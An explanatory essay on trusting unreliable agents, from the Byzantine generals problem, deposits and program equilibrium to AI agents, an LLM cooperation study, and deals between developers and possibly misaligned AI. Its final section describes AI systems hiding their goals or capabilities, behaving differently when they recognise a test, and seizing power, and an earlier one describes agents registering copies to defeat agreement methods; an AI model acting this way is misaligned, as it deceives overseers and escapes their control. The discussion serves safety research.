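Sometimes several people have to act together on what an unreliable person tells them. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease studied this problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). They imagined generals besieging a city who must agree by messenger whether to attack, although some of them may be traitors. Their practical concern was computer systems, where a faulty component can send different information to different parts of the system.

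Suppose two buyers, Anna and Ben, share a crew, and the supplier tells each of them whether his ship will arrive on the 10th or the 20th. At most one of the three is a liar. Honest buyers must plan for the same date, and if the supplier is honest, it must be the date he gave them.

The supplier tells Anna the 10th, but Ben says the supplier told him the 20th. Either Ben is lying or the supplier gave them different dates, and Anna can't tell which, because she hears the same things in both cases. She has to plan for the 10th, because the supplier may be honest. But if the supplier is the liar, Ben has heard the 20th from the supplier and the 10th from Anna, so by the same reasoning he has to plan for the 20th. The two honest buyers then plan for different dates. Lamport and his colleagues proved that exchanging more messages doesn't help.

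If a third buyer, Carla, joins them, they can solve the problem. Each buyer tells the other two which date the supplier gave her, then plans for the date she has heard most often. If the supplier told Anna and Ben the 10th and Carla the 20th, all three buyers hear the 10th twice and the 20th once, so they all plan for the 10th. If the supplier told everyone the 10th and Carla claims she was told the 20th, Anna and Ben still hear the 10th twice and the 20th once, so they plan for the 10th.

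Anna can't tell from these messages whether the supplier or Carla lied, but the group can act together without identifying or expelling the liar if it has enough honest members. To cope with *m* liars, a group needs at least 3*m* + 1 members, so seven can cope with two liars and ten with three.

Signatures that nobody can forge make the problem much easier. If the supplier signs each date he gives, Ben can't claim to have heard the 20th without a signed message giving that date. If he produces one and Anna has one giving the 10th, they both know that the supplier lied and can use a date they agreed on in advance for such cases. Three parties are now enough, and Lamport and his colleagues showed that with signed messages the honest members of a group can agree no matter how many of the others lie.

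Neither method ensures that the date is true. If the supplier tells everyone the 10th and delivers on the 20th, every buyer will plan for the 10th and pay an idle crew.

### Money behind the statement

A buyer can discourage that kind of lie by asking the supplier for a deposit that he forfeits if she can show he lied. In the earlier example, a lie brought him 3 more than honesty, and she caught half of his lies. A deposit of *D* costs a liar *D*/2 on average, so it deters him if *D* is at least 6.

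If she also wrongly accuses honest suppliers 5 per cent of the time, lying increases the chance of losing the deposit by only 45 percentage points, so the deposit must rise to at least 3/0.45, or about 6.7. An honest supplier then loses about 0.33 a round on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, he expects a total of about 16.7, almost the same as under the six-round exclusion. But a wrongly forfeited deposit goes to somebody else and the two of them keep trading, whereas a wrongful exclusion makes both of them lose the trade.

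The deposit also works when he plans to leave the business after this order, as long as he can't get it back before she has checked his statement. It can even deter a lie worth 30, which no length of exclusion could prevent. At the same rate of detection, and without false alarms, the deposit would have to be 60, which a small honest supplier might not be able to afford.

The buyer shouldn't hold the seller's deposit if she also decides whether he lied, because she earns 2 from an honest round but could take 6.7 by falsely accusing him. They need someone else to hold the money and judge the accusation, and bribing that person must cost more than the deposit is worth.

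Ethereum can avoid the need for a judge in some cases. It is a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement without a central authority. Computers called validators vote on which version of the ledger is correct. Each validator must deposit some of the network's currency and sign its votes. If it signs two votes that contradict each other in ways the rules forbid, anyone who has both can submit them as proof. The network then takes part of the validator's deposit and forces it to leave. The penalty is larger, up to the whole deposit, when many validators commit the same offence at around the same time, because this looks more like a coordinated attack.

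The prospect of forfeiting money gives validators a reason not to cheat, and expulsion prevents those that do from voting again. The proof makes false accusations unlikely, but an owner who mistakenly runs the same validator on two machines can receive the same penalty as an attacker. The rule covers only some falsehoods. A supplier under a similar rule would lose his deposit for signing two different dates for one shipment, but not for giving everyone the same false date.

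### Reading the code

When the agents are computer programs, each may be able to examine how the other will behave instead of relying on what it says. Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player writes a program that can read the other player's code before choosing a move.

Suppose the buyer submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If the supplier submits the same program, both cooperate and get 3. If he submits anything else, her program defects, and he gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by being the only one to switch programs, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though they play only once. Her program's choice depends only on his program, not on anything he announces beforehand.

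This rule is fragile because both programs defect if the supplier writes the same rule with one extra space. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust version in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019). His program cooperates immediately with a small probability, say one time in ten. Otherwise it simulates what the other program would do against it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, each may simulate the other simulating it, and so on, but eventually one simulation cooperates immediately. Every program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate. A program that always defects gets 5 one time in ten and 1 the rest of the time, so it averages 1.4, much less than the 3 it could get by cooperating.

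The buyer would struggle to use either method on an assistant that runs on a large language model. Nobody can read the billions of numbers in such a model and work out what it will do with her order. She could run it many times in simulated deals, but she would need the supplier's instructions as well as the model, and the model might behave differently if it recognised the simulation. She would also need proof, beyond the supplier's word, that the program he showed her is the one he is running.

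### Liars who change their names

Excluding the supplier, for however long, won't work if it can come back the next day under a new name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick examined this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). If new names are free, a community can't treat a known cheat worse than a newcomer, because the cheat will return as a newcomer. To deter cheating, it has to treat all newcomers badly until they have earned better. Friedman and Resnick call this paying one's dues. In their model of a large population where people sometimes make mistakes, they proved that no other equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation.

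Honest newcomers lose out when a liar can change his name. In the earlier example without false alarms, a liar had to sit out four rounds. Every newcomer must now do the same, so an honest supplier who would have expected a total of 20 when he entered the market now expects 20 × 0.9⁴, or about 13.1.

The market could charge for names instead. If a liar who gets caught has to buy a new name in the next round, a price of about 6.7 is enough to deter him. An honest supplier pays this once and can trade immediately, and the market can spend the money on something useful. But Friedman and Resnick pointed out that the fee keeps out honest people who expect to earn less than it costs. They also discussed giving each person one free name that he can't replace. This would preserve some privacy, because the name doesn't have to reveal who he is, but somebody has to make sure nobody gets two.

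AI agents make the problem worse because their owners can copy them easily. A supplier whose assistant has acquired a bad reputation can delete it and start another copy within minutes. The new copy will probably lie in the same way, but it has no record. A person who changes his name is still only one person, but the supplier can run a thousand copies at once and have them vouch for one another.

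An agent can also defeat the methods for reaching agreement through unsigned reports by registering copies of itself. Suppose nine honest firms and one dishonest one have to agree on a date. They can, since the method works for ten members with up to three liars. If the dishonest firm registers three more agents as separate members, four of the 13 members are liars, and the method still works. If it registers a fourth, five of the 14 are liars, and the method no longer guarantees agreement.

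Deposits make this attack expensive. Ethereum gives validators voting weight in proportion to their deposits, so an owner who splits a deposit among many names gains no extra influence. The same rule limits the effect of expulsion, because the network expels only the validator, and its owner can return under another name with a new deposit. The buyers could similarly require a deposit for each agent, or hold the supplier responsible for every agent he runs. In the second case they need to know who he is, but not how many copies he has.

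### How AI agents respond to different mechanisms

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of getting AI agents to cooperate. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash in four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and told each model to maximise its own points. Together the models made more than 50,000 decisions.

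The buyer and the supplier could agree to a contract under which anyone who defects alone must pay the other 3. A lone defector would then get 2 instead of 5, and a lone cooperator would get 3 instead of 0, so each agent would do better by cooperating whatever the other does.

With mediation, each agent could let a third party choose its move. For example, the mediator might cooperate for both agents if both delegate, but defect for an agent that delegates alone. An agent then never does worse by delegating, and if both delegate, both get 3. In the experiment, the agents proposed their own contracts and mediators, then voted on which to use.

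The researchers also tested repeated play with the same partner, and two reputation systems in which partners changed at random every round. One showed an agent what its partner had done in the last three rounds. The other also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows what happened in a simulation where users gradually switched to the models that earned the most:

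| Mechanism | Average payoff | After users switched models |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, with partners' partners** | 0.23 | not tested |
| **Reputation, partner's own record** | 0.32 | not tested |
| **Repeated play with one partner** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Reputation was the least effective mechanism, although Tewolde and colleagues proved that the reputation system with fuller records could in theory support cooperation as well as the other mechanisms. The models cooperated more with partners who had no record than with partners who had cooperated in the previous round, so newcomers did not have to earn trust. If this held generally, an agent would do best to change its name every round. But nobody had a record in the first round, so the difference may only reflect the models becoming less generous over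 time. The models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had just defected.

More information didn't help either. Agents that could also see how their partners' partners had behaved did slightly worse, though results varied so much between games that the difference may not mean much. In 58 per cent of their explanations under the reputation systems, the models mentioned uncertainty about what the others would do.

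These results support contracts over reputation where someone can enforce the contracts. The software in the experiments carried out every contract and mediator's plan exactly, so the agents never faced an unpaid penalty or a corrupt mediator. A contract between a buyer and a supplier in different countries could be much less reliable. Weaker models also had trouble with some of the mechanisms. GPT-4o averaged only 0.24 under mediation, while the Gemini models and Claude averaged more than 0.85.

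The comparison doesn't directly test whether to exclude liars. The records showed what agents had done, not whether they had told the truth, and an agent could punish a bad partner by defecting but could not refuse to play. Reputation might work better if agents could choose their partners. The records were also always accurate, and reputation might work worse if agents could buy false ones, as the students in Lausanne did. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may make better use of a partner's record.

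### When people are the ones who lie

AI systems also have reason to doubt what people tell them. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that people routinely lie to AI systems when testing them. To see whether a model will misbehave, a developer might tell it that nobody is watching. A developer that does this in every round of tests is a habitual liar towards its own models. A model that disqualified habitual liars would have to refuse every offer its developer made.

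Lukas Finnveden argued in *Being honest with AIs* (Redwood Research, August 2025) that distrust could become a serious problem between developers and AI systems. Developers may accidentally create AI systems whose goals conflict with their own. A developer could offer such a system payment to reveal its goals, stop hiding what it can do or help make later systems safer. The payment might be computing time, or money for a cause it favours. Both sides could gain, but only if the system believes the offer.

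Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* identifies people's difficulty in making believable promises as the main obstacle to such deals. A developer can offer more to make up for the doubt, but the amount needed rises quickly as genuine offers become rarer. Suppose a system would lose 2 units of value by revealing its goals in response to a fake offer. If half of the offers it sees are genuine, it must gain more than 2 units from a genuine one to make revealing its goals worthwhile. If only one in 100 is genuine, it must gain more than 198. Very generous offers may also make the system more suspicious.

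Finnveden doesn't ask developers to stop lying to their models altogether. They could still give a model false information about how to make weapons, or a fake opportunity to seize power. He proposes three narrower policies, which they could adopt separately or together:

- **No fake deals.** Developers would not lie to models in situations where they may one day want to make honest deals, or create convincing imitations of those situations.
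- **A marker for honest statements.** They would choose a particular piece of text and never lie to a model in any conversation where they had included it.
- **Compensation.** If a model harmed its own interests by helping them, especially because they had deceived it, they would try to make up the loss later.

The marker resembles the signatures that helped Anna and Ben, but it is easier to forge. Finnveden knows of no way for a language model to check a cryptographic signature without outside tools, so the developer would have to filter the marker out of other people's messages. Forethought turned the idea into a draft policy for an imaginary company. Only designated administrators could use the marker, and a compliance officer would review all uses quarterly and publish a report. The marker would identify the speaker, but he could still lie, so the model would have to depend on the company's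 record of keeping to its policy.

Finnveden thinks developers should start building that record now. He criticises a past experiment in which researchers offered a model something like a deal but didn't follow through when it confessed. He is more positive about an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt, who offered Anthropic's model Claude a deal to reveal its objections to its training and kept the main promises. But the prompt still contained false statements about how Anthropic trained its models. Finnveden suggests that researchers in this position should tell the model which promises they guarantee and admit that other things it has been told may be false.

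One objection is that even limited honesty would make safety tests less useful. Researchers learn how a model behaves by putting it in many strange situations, and a ban on fake deals would rule out some of them. Finnveden replies that researchers could still offer the model fake chances to misbehave, which would reveal much of what they want to know. But he accepts that honesty conflicts with testing when a model must withstand every possible kind of trick. Developers would have to test that model with fake deals too, and he says they should then warn it to expect them. They could not then expect it to believe a genuine offer.

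Another objection is that good faith isn't enough when the stakes are high. A commenter on *Being honest with AIs* argued that such deals would need a contract with "real bite". An AI system can't sue a developer who breaks a promise, because it is not a legal person. Redwood Research therefore suggests the developer could donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the system's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could check whether the system had kept its side of the deal. Like the supplier's deposit, this puts the money out of the developer's reach, but the system still has to trust the trustees.

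*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that honesty would remove only one of several obstacles. A model may offer little that its developer can't get more cheaply elsewhere. A company may have no authority to promise what the model wants, particularly if it wants a share of humanity's future resources. The developer may also be unable to check whether the model is keeping its promises, such as a promise not to seize power later. If a system's wants take very few resources to satisfy, it may be wrong to satisfy them only in exchange for help.

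Future AI systems may also lack goals stable enough for a long-term bargain. Forethought acknowledges that the idea of wanting something may not apply to them, and that it is unclear whether a deal would be with a model, one of its copies or a larger system of many copies. A promise to one copy may mean little to another that has no memory of it. But some simple deals don't need stable goals. According to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, they can work if a system behaves better when offered a deal and responds to whether people follow through.

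Because trust is so hard to establish, *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete quickly, with payments the developer can't take back. Honesty policies would then be a backup. For example, a model might point out sabotage that its developer can verify the same day, and immediately get computing time to use as it likes. The model would not have to believe any promise about the distant future, just as the buyer need not believe the supplier's dates if she pays on delivery. But while the buyer can inspect the steel herself, the developer controls much of what the model sees, so the model would also need some reason to believe that the payment was real.
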